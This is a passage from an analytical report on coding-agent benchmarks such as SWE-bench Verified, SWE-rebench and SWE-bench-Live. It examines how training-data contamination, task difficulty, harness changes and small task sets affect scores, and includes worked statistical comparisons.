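Some of this drop occurs because the remaining tasks are harder. Tasks that would take a developer more than an hour make up 15% of these 174 tasks but 9% of the full set. If each system had kept its usual success rate at each level of difficulty, its score would still have fallen by about 3 points. That leaves roughly 2 to 5 points that contamination might explain.

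Wu and colleagues highlight a larger effect on tasks that take one to four hours, where scores fell by at least a fifth. But only 21 or 25 of these tasks remain after filtering, and each system solved only about two fewer than expected from its original rate. They also found that the overall drop shrank from 42.5% of the original score for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model, and concluded that newer models generalize better. A model that can solve most of the tasks may also have less to gain from knowing the answers.

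The estimate could be too high or too low. A task counts as clean if developers have since replaced the fixed code. Code that developers keep rewriting may be harder to repair, which would inflate the estimate. But the original pull requests for these tasks are still public. If the models trained on them, the supposedly clean tasks are also contaminated, and the true effect is larger than estimated.

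Chen and colleagues measured how much familiarity with a project helps models by disguising the projects. Their program renames files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the issue, reorders definitions and rewrites some of the code near the bug without fixing it. The agent works on the disguised version, and the program translates the agent's changes back before grading. The full disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the issue had almost none.

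Misleading names could make any code harder to understand, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, which are newer than the model. It solved 17.27% with or without the misleading names, but that is only 19 tasks, too few to rule out a modest drop. The misleading names increased its average number of actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, which is clearer evidence that the model relied on familiar names in the older projects. The experiment can't show whether those names helped it navigate the code or recall particular fixes.

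### The case for date filtering

If the size of the effect is so uncertain, it makes sense to use tasks that a model cannot have seen. The argument that a recent task is safe has four premises:

1. The model's training cutoff is known and true.
2. Nothing that gives away the fix existed before that date.
3. No later training added it.
4. The agent cannot look it up during the test.

If all four hold, a correct answer cannot come from knowledge of the solution. Familiarity with the project can still help.

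Cutoff dates usually come from the company that trained the model, and outsiders cannot check them directly. When a company published no date, Wu and colleagues assumed a cutoff three months before release, which could easily be wrong by enough to affect a monthly set of tasks. An evaluator can leave a margin of several months after the stated date, or use the release date instead. Memory probes on tasks from just after the stated cutoff can also reveal a wrong date, though a model that recalls nothing may still have seen those tasks.

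A solution may be older than its pull request. An issue may stay open for two years before anyone submits a fix, and a user may post a working solution in the discussion during that time. Developers also copy code between projects, so a new fix may contain old code. When Wu and colleagues tested their method on projects newer than the training data, code reused from older projects was the main cause of 90.3% of the false alarms. Using the date of the issue avoids the problem of old discussions, and searching older public code for the lines in the reference patch would catch some of the copied fixes.

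Training can also continue after the published cutoff, which may apply only to the main collection of training text. Companies may then train their models on coding exercises, and *SWE-rebench* warns that test tasks can enter at either stage. A company can also update the model behind an online service without changing the model's name. Evaluators can reduce this risk by recording the exact version they tested and using tasks created after its release.

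Benchmark builders can try to keep their files out of later training. OpenAI recommends protecting them with passwords and adding canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that mark a file as test material so that companies can filter it out. But these measures protect only the benchmark's copy, because the original pull request stays on GitHub with no password or canary.

Using only recent tasks does not prevent an agent from looking up the answer, because even last week's fix is already public. To prevent this, a benchmark must block the agent's access to the internet and to later versions of the code. But as Dan and colleagues acknowledge about SWE-Bench Pro V2, blocking access cannot stop a model from reproducing a fix it saw in training. A live benchmark therefore needs both recent tasks and blocked access.

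### Training cutoff or release date

SWE-Bench++ and SWE-rebench both use dates to address contamination. Wang and colleagues score each model on SWE-Bench++ using only pull requests created after the model's published cutoff. They call this "a strong heuristic rather than a formal guarantee", since the code may have appeared elsewhere earlier. SWE-rebench instead uses the model's release date, and it still reports results that include issues created before that date, but marks them as possibly contaminated.

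Suppose a model has a training cutoff in January and is released in June. A user filed an issue the previous December, and a developer submits the fix in March. The SWE-Bench++ rule accepts this task because the pull request is newer than the cutoff. SWE-rebench marks it as potentially contaminated because the issue is older than the release. If the issue were instead filed in July, after the release, SWE-rebench would leave it unmarked, and its fix would also pass the SWE-Bench++ rule.

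The release date is therefore the safer choice. It doesn't depend on the company's stated cutoff, it covers any training between the cutoff and the release, and comparing it with the issue's date rules out old discussions. But it makes new models hard to test. On the day a model comes out, no tasks are newer than its release, and people most want its score in the weeks that follow. In the first SWE-rebench comparison, which included tasks from March and April 2025, 9 of the 13 entries were models released after March 1, so their results could include issues older than the model.

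The cutoff rule lets an evaluator use several months of tasks right away, but the evaluator has to trust the company's stated cutoff date. It also means that models with different cutoffs are tested on different tasks, whereas marking results lets every model attempt the same set. A sensible compromise is to publish the early result with a mark and test the model again once enough newer tasks exist.

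### How a fresh task ages

Whether a task is fresh depends on the model being tested. Once developers merge a fix into a project, any company that later collects the project's code for training also collects the fix. The benchmark then publishes the issue, patch and tests together. Public rankings may also include records of agents' attempts, so a later model could train on several correct solutions to the same task.

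Tasks that are newer than one model's training data can be older than the next model's cutoff within a few months. Prathifkumar and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training cutoff they give as November 2024, on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. Claude 4 came out in May 2025 with a cutoff of March 2025, so a date filter would exclude those tasks for that model.

The tasks will stay out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data as long as nobody trains it further. An old set can therefore still test old models fairly, but testing newer ones requires new tasks. Keeping tasks private slows contamination, but the builders of a benchmark with public tasks have to keep adding more.

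### Training on tasks from the same pipeline

A model can improve at a benchmark without training on any of its tasks. *SWE-rebench* introduced a public collection of tasks, most of which are for training agents. A company could remove every test task from this collection and still train its model on thousands of very similar ones.

Wang and colleagues show that even a small amount of such training can help. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on about 5,000 records of agents working on artificial tasks, and it then solved 5 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. Adding 145 records from SWE-Bench++, each from a different issue, raised this to 11, and adding 800 raised it to 20. The test contained no Python tasks and none of the projects in the SWE-Bench++ training data, so the model was not recalling solutions or using knowledge of a particular project.

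Part of the gain is probably real skill at finding and fixing faults. The variety of the training tasks mattered, as you would expect if the model was learning something general. When Wang and colleagues added 179 records from only 44 issues, the model solved 7 tasks, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

But a model also learns how to take this kind of test, including which kinds of patches tend to pass and how to operate the harness. Knowing how to operate the harness can by itself make a large difference to a weak model. In the SWE-rebench evaluation, a larger version of Qwen2.5-Coder often invented the output of its own commands or got stuck repeating formatting errors, and those runs ended without a serious attempt at a fix.

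Neither a date filter nor a memory probe can detect this kind of preparation, because there is no leaked solution to find. Evaluators can ask companies which task collections they trained their models on. They can also test the model on maintenance work in a different format, where knowing how SWE-bench tasks usually look would be less useful.

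## Why scores differ between fixed and fresh tasks

Coding agents usually score lower on newly collected tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination could cause this, but the new tasks also come from other projects, often require larger changes and have had less human checking.

### Two comparisons from 2025

When Zhang and colleagues launched SWE-bench-Live, their best system was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands harness, limited to 60 rounds of action per task. It resolved 19.25% of the 1,319 new tasks. The top published scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 60% at the time, but many of those systems spent far more effort on each task. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their system on SWE-bench Verified with the same settings, and it resolved 43.20%.

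The Nebius team found a similar gap for some models. In *SWE-rebench*, they used one simple harness to run seven open models five times each on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
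| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

The published pass@5 figures are consistent with a set of about 105 new tasks. With that many tasks, DeepSeek-V3-0324's score on the new set has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 4 points. Chance could explain the gaps of 2 to 4 points, but it cannot plausibly explain an 18-point gap.

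DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the new tasks. This could mean the later training helped mainly with familiar tasks. But the March version led by 2.6 points on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025, so the pattern may be noise.

### Six explanations and their predictions

Each of the likely causes predicts something different.

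| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Each model's score drops on tasks newer than its own training cutoff |
| Harder tasks | The gap shrinks between tasks of similar difficulty, and also appears in models that have seen neither set |
| Different projects | The gap disappears when both sets come from the same projects |
| Human filtering of SWE-bench Verified | Scores on the unfiltered SWE-bench are closer to scores on new tasks |
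| Faulty automatic tasks | Some new tasks defeat every model, however many attempts it makes |
| Harnesses tuned to SWE-bench | The gap shrinks with a simple, general harness |

Several of these can be true at once, and the 2025 data can test some of them.

### New tasks from old projects

SWE-bench-Live has 216 tasks from eight projects that SWE-bench also uses. Zhang and colleagues' system resolved 22.96% of these and 18.89% of the other 1,103. They took this as evidence that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench's projects. The system did better on the eight projects even though they are much larger, averaging 223,000 lines of code against 68,000 for the others, and it generally did worse on large projects.

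The difference is small enough to be chance, though. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2296 \times 0.7704}{216} + \frac{0.1889 \times 0.8111}{1103}} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. The observed difference of 4.1 points is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in five. Tasks from the same project also tend to resemble each other, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula suggests.

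The 216 tasks are also a poor sample of SWE-bench. Matplotlib supplies 85 of them and Pylint, a code checker, supplies 57. By Willison's count, 1,465 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from Django, SymPy and scikit-learn. Only 2 of the 216 come from those three projects, both from SymPy. If agents have an advantage mainly on Django, this comparison would miss it because it includes no Django tasks.

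Even so, the result makes it less likely that different projects explain the gap. On new tasks from SWE-bench's own projects, the system still scored 20 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified. Unfamiliar projects can account for only a small part of the gap, unless Django's tasks are much easier than the rest.

### Before and after the training cutoff

The issues in SWE-bench-Live's first release are spread fairly evenly from January 2024 to April 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated February 19, 2025, and Prathifkumar and colleagues give the model's training cutoff as November 2024. About two-thirds of the issues are therefore older than the cutoff and could have been in the model's training data.

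If contamination were raising the scores on those older issues, the resolved rate should fall for issues filed after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend in the rate from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and recovered in the next, the only full quarter after the cutoff.

This test could still miss a moderate effect. Each quarter has roughly 250 tasks, so comparing the last quarter with the four before it gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses the standard rule that a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is almost 8 points. Dating tasks by their issues also weakens the comparison, because developers may have fixed an issue from September 2024 after the cutoff.

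SWE-bench Verified may also be more contaminated than ordinary project history because its tasks and answers circulate as a ready-made dataset. The flat trend is therefore evidence against a large benefit from training on GitHub in general, but a model might still benefit from having trained on SWE-bench itself. Wu and colleagues removed tasks that later models had probably seen and found a drop of only about 2 to 5 points that contamination might explain, far less than the 24-point gap.

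### Patch size and human filtering

Difficulty has a clearer effect on scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose reference patch changed fewer than five lines in a single file. Its success rate fell below 10% when the patch changed more than 100 lines or touched at least three files, and it resolved no tasks whose patch touched seven or more files.

SWE-bench-Live has more of these large changes. Its reference patches average 102.6 lines and 3.3 files, while Jimenez and colleagues give averages of 32.8 lines and 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. A few very large patches raise the averages. The medians are closer, at 24 lines for SWE-bench-Live and about 15 for SWE-bench.

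Patch size probably explains only part of the gap. Even on the smallest fixes, the system scored 48%, only slightly above its 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified as a whole. For size alone to explain the gap, nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would have to be tiny, single-file fixes, which seems unlikely given the median patch size in SWE-bench, the larger set they came from.

Human filtering could account for much of the rest of the gap. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench roughly doubled GPT-4o's score. If similar screening also doubled the SWE-bench-Live score, 19.25% would become about 40%. This estimate is rough because a stronger model might gain less, and part of GPT-4o's rise came from a larger share of easy tasks. Still, a twofold gap can arise without contamination. A fairer comparison would use the original, unfiltered SWE-bench.

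The SWE-rebench tasks are closer to SWE-bench in size because the Nebius team limited them to patches that touch at most three files. But they had no comparable human screening, and the team acknowledges that faulty tasks may lower the scores. Even with five attempts per task, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved only 32.4% of the new tasks at least once, compared with 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-rebench (2026), the benchmark's public ranking, shows a similar sign. With five attempts each, all the ranked models together solved 72.5% of the October 2025 tasks. The rest may have been faulty or just very hard, and only inspecting each one could show which. In February 2026, the Nebius team began supplying, for some tasks, the names of the functions that the tests call, so that valid solutions would not fail for using different names.

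Tuned harnesses are a weaker explanation for the gap. DeepSeek-V3-0324 still had an 18-point gap with the Nebius team's simple harness. *Harness or Model?* (2026) cites a study by Vats and Golev that ran the same models on 50 tasks in three open-source harnesses. Pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point difference was clearly more than chance. A harness can matter more when the model has little context space. In another study the paper cites, when context space was tight, shortening old command output roughly doubled the share of fail-to-pass tests that passed. It made almost no difference otherwise.

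### The gap in 2026

Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its SWE-bench Verified ranking because the top scores leave little room for improvement. Slightly older models allow a more useful comparison. The table shows eight of them and their scores on 57 SWE-rebench tasks from February 2026. All eight were available before that month, so their training could not have included the fixes for those tasks.

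| Model | SWE-bench Verified, run by Vals AI | SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 64.4% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 52.5% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4% | 58.7% | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.6% | 60.9% | 6.7 |
| Devstral 2 | 62.8% | 48.8% | 14.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 57.4% | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6% | 33.3% | 0.3 |

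The average gap is about 10 points, and most of these models keep more than four-fifths of their score. With only 57 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 6 points. Averaging over the eight models does little to reduce this error, because they all attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard month would lower every score.

A modest change in task difficulty could also produce gaps of this size. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 resolved about 79% of the tasks that would take a developer up to an hour and 38% of the longer ones, which make up 9% of the benchmark. If the longer tasks made up a little over a third, GPT-5.2's score would fall to about 64%, which is its score on the February tasks.

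The two rankings also use different harnesses and settings, so any one model's scores can't be compared precisely. Chen and colleagues kept the harness and settings the same and found a larger gap. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026.

The experiment with disguised projects gives a rough idea of how much familiarity contributes. The full disguise lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified to 35.6%, which removes 11.2 points of the 29.5-point gap. Some of the remaining 18.3 points between disguised old tasks and new ones could still come from memory, since a model may have learned the idea behind a fix and can apply it to a disguised project, but differences between the tasks probably account for much of it.

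Low effort may have widened this gap too. GPT-5.4-mini scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified when Vals AI ran it with the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. Those runs used an average of 1.76 million tokens per task, compared with about 67,000 in Chen and colleagues' runs. A model that stops early can still make simple repairs but is more likely to fail at long ones, so its score will fall further on a harder set of tasks.

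### How to isolate contamination

A better experiment would compare similar tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, then check whether the same difference appears in a model with another cutoff. Suppose researchers collect early and late tasks from the same projects and match them by patch size, length of issue and quality of tests. Model X has a cutoff between the two periods, so it may have seen the early solutions. Model Y has a cutoff before both periods and has seen neither set. If $X_E$ and $X_L$ are X's scores on the early and late tasks, and $Y_E$ and $Y_L$ are Y's scores, the estimated effect of contamination is

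$$(X_E - X_L) - (Y_E - Y_L)$$

For example, model X's score might fall from 60% on early tasks to 45% on late ones, while model Y's falls from 50% to 42%. Y's 8-point drop cannot come from contamination, so it measures how much harder the late tasks are. Subtracting it from X's 15-point drop leaves 7 points as the estimated effect of contamination on X.

Adding models with different training cutoffs makes the test stronger. If every model's score falls in the same month, the tasks probably became harder, but contamination is the more likely cause if each score falls just after that model's own cutoff. All models should attempt both sets with the same harness, settings and number of runs, and without internet access.

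The calculation assumes that harder tasks would lower both scores by the same amount, which is unlikely if X is much stronger than Y. Suitable comparison models are also often missing. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* examines results from 12 models on 11 benchmarks, nine of which had no model with a training cutoff before the benchmark's release. A stable effect, about seven times its standard error, appeared only with a benchmark released in the middle of the models' cutoff dates, with models of similar ability on both sides. SWE-bench Verified also lacks suitable comparison models, because the models that predate its tasks are far weaker than current ones.

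Matching tasks by difficulty is also hard, because contamination may have raised the success rates used to measure it. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) describes a model that predicts a task's difficulty before any agent attempts it. A task that turns out easier than predicted may be familiar to the agents, and one that turns out harder may be faulty. These predictions could help researchers choose matching tasks, but they cannot measure contamination that helps equally on every task, because the method measures difficulty relative to the benchmark's average.

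Testing each model only on tasks newer than itself is simpler, but differences in scores can then reflect changes in the tasks as well as in the models. *CurveShift* (2026) applies this filter to LiveCodeBench's contest problems, which leaves about 15% of the model-problem pairs. It presents the result as a check on its main findings, not a correction for contamination, because the mix of problems also changes over time.

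### Partial versions of the experiment

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, compares two models' scores on tasks from before and after their cutoffs at three levels of difficulty. On easy tasks, o4-mini scored 64.6 on those from before its cutoff and 42.1 on those from after it, but on medium and hard tasks it scored higher on the newer ones. GPT-5 did not consistently score higher on older tasks either. The uncertainty is large because only 40 tasks are split among these groups. The benchmark also does not test software maintenance.

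*PROBE* (2026) is closer to maintenance, since its agents search real projects for bugs. The researchers ordered each project's known bugs by when developers fixed them, then checked whether agents were more likely to find the earlier ones. Comparing bugs within the same project keeps changes in the mix of projects from affecting the result. They compared the results with 100,000 random shuffles of each agent's record of found bugs, and saw no evidence that agents favored earlier or later fixes. The test works only for a model whose training cutoff falls within the period studied, because a model trained on all of the fixes, or none of them, would show no difference.

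Other researchers change the tasks instead of comparing dates. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions with the same harness. The 13.3-point drop may reflect familiarity with the originals, but the altered tasks could also be harder. Testing a model of similar ability that predates the originals on both versions would help separate these explanations.

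Chen and colleagues come closest, because they disguised both old and new tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score fell only on the old ones. But the model solved so few of the new tasks that a drop in the same proportion would have meant solving only four or five fewer, a difference that is hard to tell from chance.

None of these four studies compares similar maintenance tasks from before and after several models' training cutoffs, which may be because the comparison requires so many tasks. If the models succeed about half the time, and one model's success on a task doesn't predict another's, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect requires about 3,100 tasks from each period. If the models tend to succeed on the same tasks, half as many might be enough. Running each task several times would reduce the number further, but 57 tasks would still be far too few.

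Live benchmarks could build such a set over several years if they kept testing older models on new tasks. SWE-rebench's February 2026 ranking has scores for 34 models and agents but none for more than 60 other entries, most of them older models. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether a newer model did worse in February because it had not seen the fixes or because that month's tasks were harder.

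## Comparing scores when the tasks keep changing

The best score on the SWE-rebench ranking rose from 52.9% on the January 2026 tasks to 65.3% on the February ones. Better models explain little of that rise, because the February leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 13.6 points lower (51.7%) on the January tasks. A higher score on newer tasks can come from a better model, easier tasks, a changed harness or luck in which tasks the builders collected.

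### GPT-4.1's fall in early 2025

In *SWE-rebench*, the Nebius team compared models on tasks from two time windows, or ranges of task creation dates. GPT-4.1 resolved 31.1% of the tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% of those from March and April. The team called it the only model whose performance noticeably declined.

The published error margins measure only run-to-run error. The team ran each model five times on the same tasks, and the margins show how much the average would vary if they repeated those runs. They are 0.79 points for January and 1.09 for March and April, which gives a combined margin of √(0.79² + 1.09²), or about 1.35 points. The fall of 4.4 points is more than three times as large, so run-to-run variation alone is unlikely to explain it. But the margins leave out sampling error, which comes from the choice of tasks. Another hundred issues from the same months would have given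 a different score, however often the model attempted them.

To estimate the sampling error, you need the number of tasks in each window, which the team did not state. The pass@5 figures reveal it, because the number of tasks that a model solved at least once in five runs must be a whole number. All 13 January figures match fractions of 117, and all 13 figures for March and April match fractions of 105. GPT-4.1's figures, for example, are 52/117 (44.4%) and 41/105 (39.0%). The standard error of the difference is then about

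$$\sqrt{\frac{0.311 \times 0.689}{117} + \frac{0.267 \times 0.733}{105}} \approx 0.061$$

or 6.1 points. If GPT-4.1's true success rate had stayed the same, a difference of at least 4.4 points would still occur nearly half the time.

This formula treats each score as a single run. Averaging five runs removes some of the random variation, but the pass@5 figures limit how much. Even if GPT-4.1 had succeeded equally often on every task it ever solved, the standard error would be 4.6 points, still slightly more than the fall. Further runs would barely help, and the team would have needed roughly 900 to 1,600 tasks in each window to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.4-point change.

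On average, the other 12 entries scored about one point higher in March and April than in January, so the later tasks were not harder for every model. But most of those models were much weaker than GPT-4.1, so their scores provide little evidence about the difficult tasks that only GPT-4.1 could solve.

### Two models on the same tasks

Comparing two models within one window is more precise, because both attempt the same easy and hard tasks. An unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when you subtract one from the other. What remains depends on the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. If model A alone solves $b$ of the $n$ tasks and model B alone solves $c$, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

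$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose model A solves 37 of 57 tasks and model B solves 31, giving A a lead of 10.5 percentage points. A solves eight tasks that B fails, and B solves two that A fails. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the lead is 5.4 points, and the lead is almost two standard errors. If they had attempted separate sets of 57 tasks, the standard error would be 9.1 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Calculating the smaller standard error requires each model's result on each task, which a ranking of total scores does not provide.

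Even a paired comparison can mislead when the task set is small. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% on the 48 January 2026 tasks, and Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9%. The notes on the SWE-rebench ranking described this lead as substantial, though it amounted to about three tasks. In February, Kimi K2.5 led by 1.1 points.

### How SWE-rebench changed in 2026

Until early 2026, the Nebius team scored models on small monthly batches, with 47 tasks in November 2025, 48 in January and 57 in February. The next batch had 110 tasks from March, April and part of May, and the team intends to keep using larger batches, according to AI-Radar's news report *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. Going from 57 tasks to 110 cuts sampling error by a little over a quarter, but readers wait longer for each update, and a single score covers several months.

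Visitors to the ranking can also choose a wider time window. This adds tasks, but any model that the team did not test on the whole window loses its score. A wider window also includes more tasks that predate the newest models, which the ranking marks as possibly contaminated.

The team also changed its rules in February. It cut a worked example of a program repair from the instructions and dropped the 80-step limit, explaining that newer models could plan without an example and rarely got stuck in endless loops. The only remaining limit is 128,000 tokens of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The same update added the function names that now accompany some tasks.

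The table compares systems that attempted both the January and February tasks. Most of the January scores come from the news site AI-Radar.

| System | January 2026, 48 tasks | February 2026, 57 tasks | Rise in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | 13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 13.6 |
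| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | 14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |

All eight scores rose, seven of them by more than 13 points. The standard error of each model's change is at most about 10 points, so some of the rise could be luck shared by all the models.

Two results suggest that the old step limit had only a small effect on scores. If it had been holding scores down, the models that take the most steps should have gained the most. But Qwen3-Coder-Next, which averaged about 154 steps per task in February, nearly twice the old limit, gained only about as much as Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier test, the team let GPT-5 at high effort take 160 steps instead of 80 on the September 2025 tasks, and its score rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%.

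Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, so the removal of the demonstration and the step limit should not have affected it. It gained 8 points less than the same model did in the Nebius team's harness, which could mean the new rules mattered. But with around 50 tasks a month, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the tasks, the team would have to run some models on the February tasks under the old rules as well.

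SWE-bench-Live adds new tasks to its existing ones. It grew from 1,319 tasks in May 2025 to 1,565 in June, according to the benchmark's website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). The number of repositories grew much faster, from 93 to 164, so the mix of projects also changed. A system that solved 19% of the original tasks and 25% of the new ones would see its total rise to almost 20% without having improved. Because the older tasks still count, even a large change in the newest tasks may barely affect the overall score.

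### The ranking in spring 2026

In early May 2026, the SWE-rebench ranking still covered the 57 February tasks, which come from 46 repositories. These are its top ten entries.

| Entry | Resolved rate | Run-to-run error in points | Pass@5 | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 0.66 | 70.2% | $1.12 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 64.4% | 1.85 | 73.7% | $0.62 |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 0.86 | 70.2% | $0.76 |
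| Junie | 62.8% | 1.02 | 68.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 62.8% | 1.79 | 70.2% | $0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.7% | 0.74 | 71.9% | $0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.3% | 0.76 | 75.4% | $0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 1.45 | 73.7% | $0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 0.89 | 70.2% | $1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 0.71 | 69.6% | $1.18 |

The tenth entry is 5.3 points, or about three tasks, behind the first. The twentieth, the coding tool Cursor, is about four tasks behind, so the order within this group is weak evidence of which model is best.

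Repeated runs do show differences in reliability. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 tasks at least once and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 40, but DeepSeek solved only 24 in all five runs, compared with 34 for Claude. The number or share of tasks a model solves in all *k* runs is called pass^k. It is useful to anyone who plans to let an agent work without checking each result.

Later results could easily lead a reader to mistake an improvement for a decline. GPT-5.4 scored 62.8% on the February tasks, while its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 58.9% at the same effort setting, according to the technology news site The WinCentral. The two scores come from different tasks. The site also reports that GPT-5.5 solved 51 tasks in all five runs. That would be 89% of the February set, so a model that averages 58.9% must have been tested on a larger set, probably the batch of 110. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4 solved only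 39 tasks in all five runs, so the newer model looks more reliable despite its lower published score.

In Vals AI's archived ranking for SWE-bench Verified, the three best models score between 96.2% and 97.0%, a difference of only four tasks. The benchmark is saturated, which means that its scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

A live benchmark can become saturated too, because models keep improving and new tasks are not necessarily harder. The real maximum may also be well below 100%. In February, no entry solved more than 75.4% of the tasks, even when one success in five runs counted as solving a task, and some of the remaining tasks may have been faulty. If so, models scoring 65% have less room to improve than it seems. The builders can restore some of that room by choosing harder tasks, but every model's score will then fall, and a reader comparing months could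 mistake this for a decline in the models' ability.

### When the harness changes and the model does not

Many developers use a coding agent whose maker updates the harness every few days. If the agent seems to get worse after an update, they tend to blame the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the harness separately by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

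The study found no statistically significant improvement in the resolved rate across releases, and some early releases beat later ones. With 50 tasks, each worth two percentage points, it could have missed a gain of a few points. The increase in resource use was clearer, as later releases used almost twice as many tokens and tool calls.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that releases with many new features tended to have higher resolved rates (correlation 0.438) but used more tokens. Declines most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model or decides what text to send it. The developers' automatic checks caught none of the documented declines. These correlations come from one harness and have many possible explanations, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test.

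The five harnesses the researchers studied averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so two monthly scores for the same product could be dozens of releases apart. The model may also change while the product's name stays the same. The coding agent Junie used Gemini 3 Flash by default in the Nebius team's January test, but the team reran it for February with Claude Opus 4.6 as its main model. A product may also use more than one model in a single test. When the team tested Claude Code in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model, about 30% of its steps came from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores for such products should be reported with the harness version and the models used.

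Keeping one harness forever is not a good solution either, because a harness that suits one generation of models may hold back the next. In October 2025, GLM-4.6 reached the 80-step limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5. When a benchmark's builders change the harness, they can run a few models under both the old and new versions for one month to measure how much of the change in score comes from the harness. This doubles the cost of testing those models.

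Changes to the grading can also make old and new scores hard to compare. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes an update to a coding benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI. The update introduced three runs per model and a panel of AI models as judges. These changes should make the new scores more stable, but readers cannot safely compare the new scores with the old ones. The changes also do not reduce the error that comes from sampling one set of tasks instead of another.

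### Four ways to make scores comparable

Suppose model A resolves 50 of 100 January tasks, and model B, released later, resolves 60 of 100 June tasks. B appears to be 10 points better.

The most direct check is to run A on the June tasks. If it scores 57, B's lead on the same tasks is only 3 points, and the other 7 come from easier tasks, a different harness or chance. The main cost is model fees. At the prices on the SWE-rebench ranking, five runs of all 34 entries on the 57 February tasks would cost about $6,700, and the bill grows with every old model the builders keep. Old models also drop out over time, as when the Nebius team stopped testing GPT-4.1 in January 2026. Once a company withdraws a model from its service, outsiders can no longer run it.

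Rerunning old models is useful on fixed benchmarks too, where published scores often come from different harnesses. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran models going back to GPT-4o with the same setup, after first validating that setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

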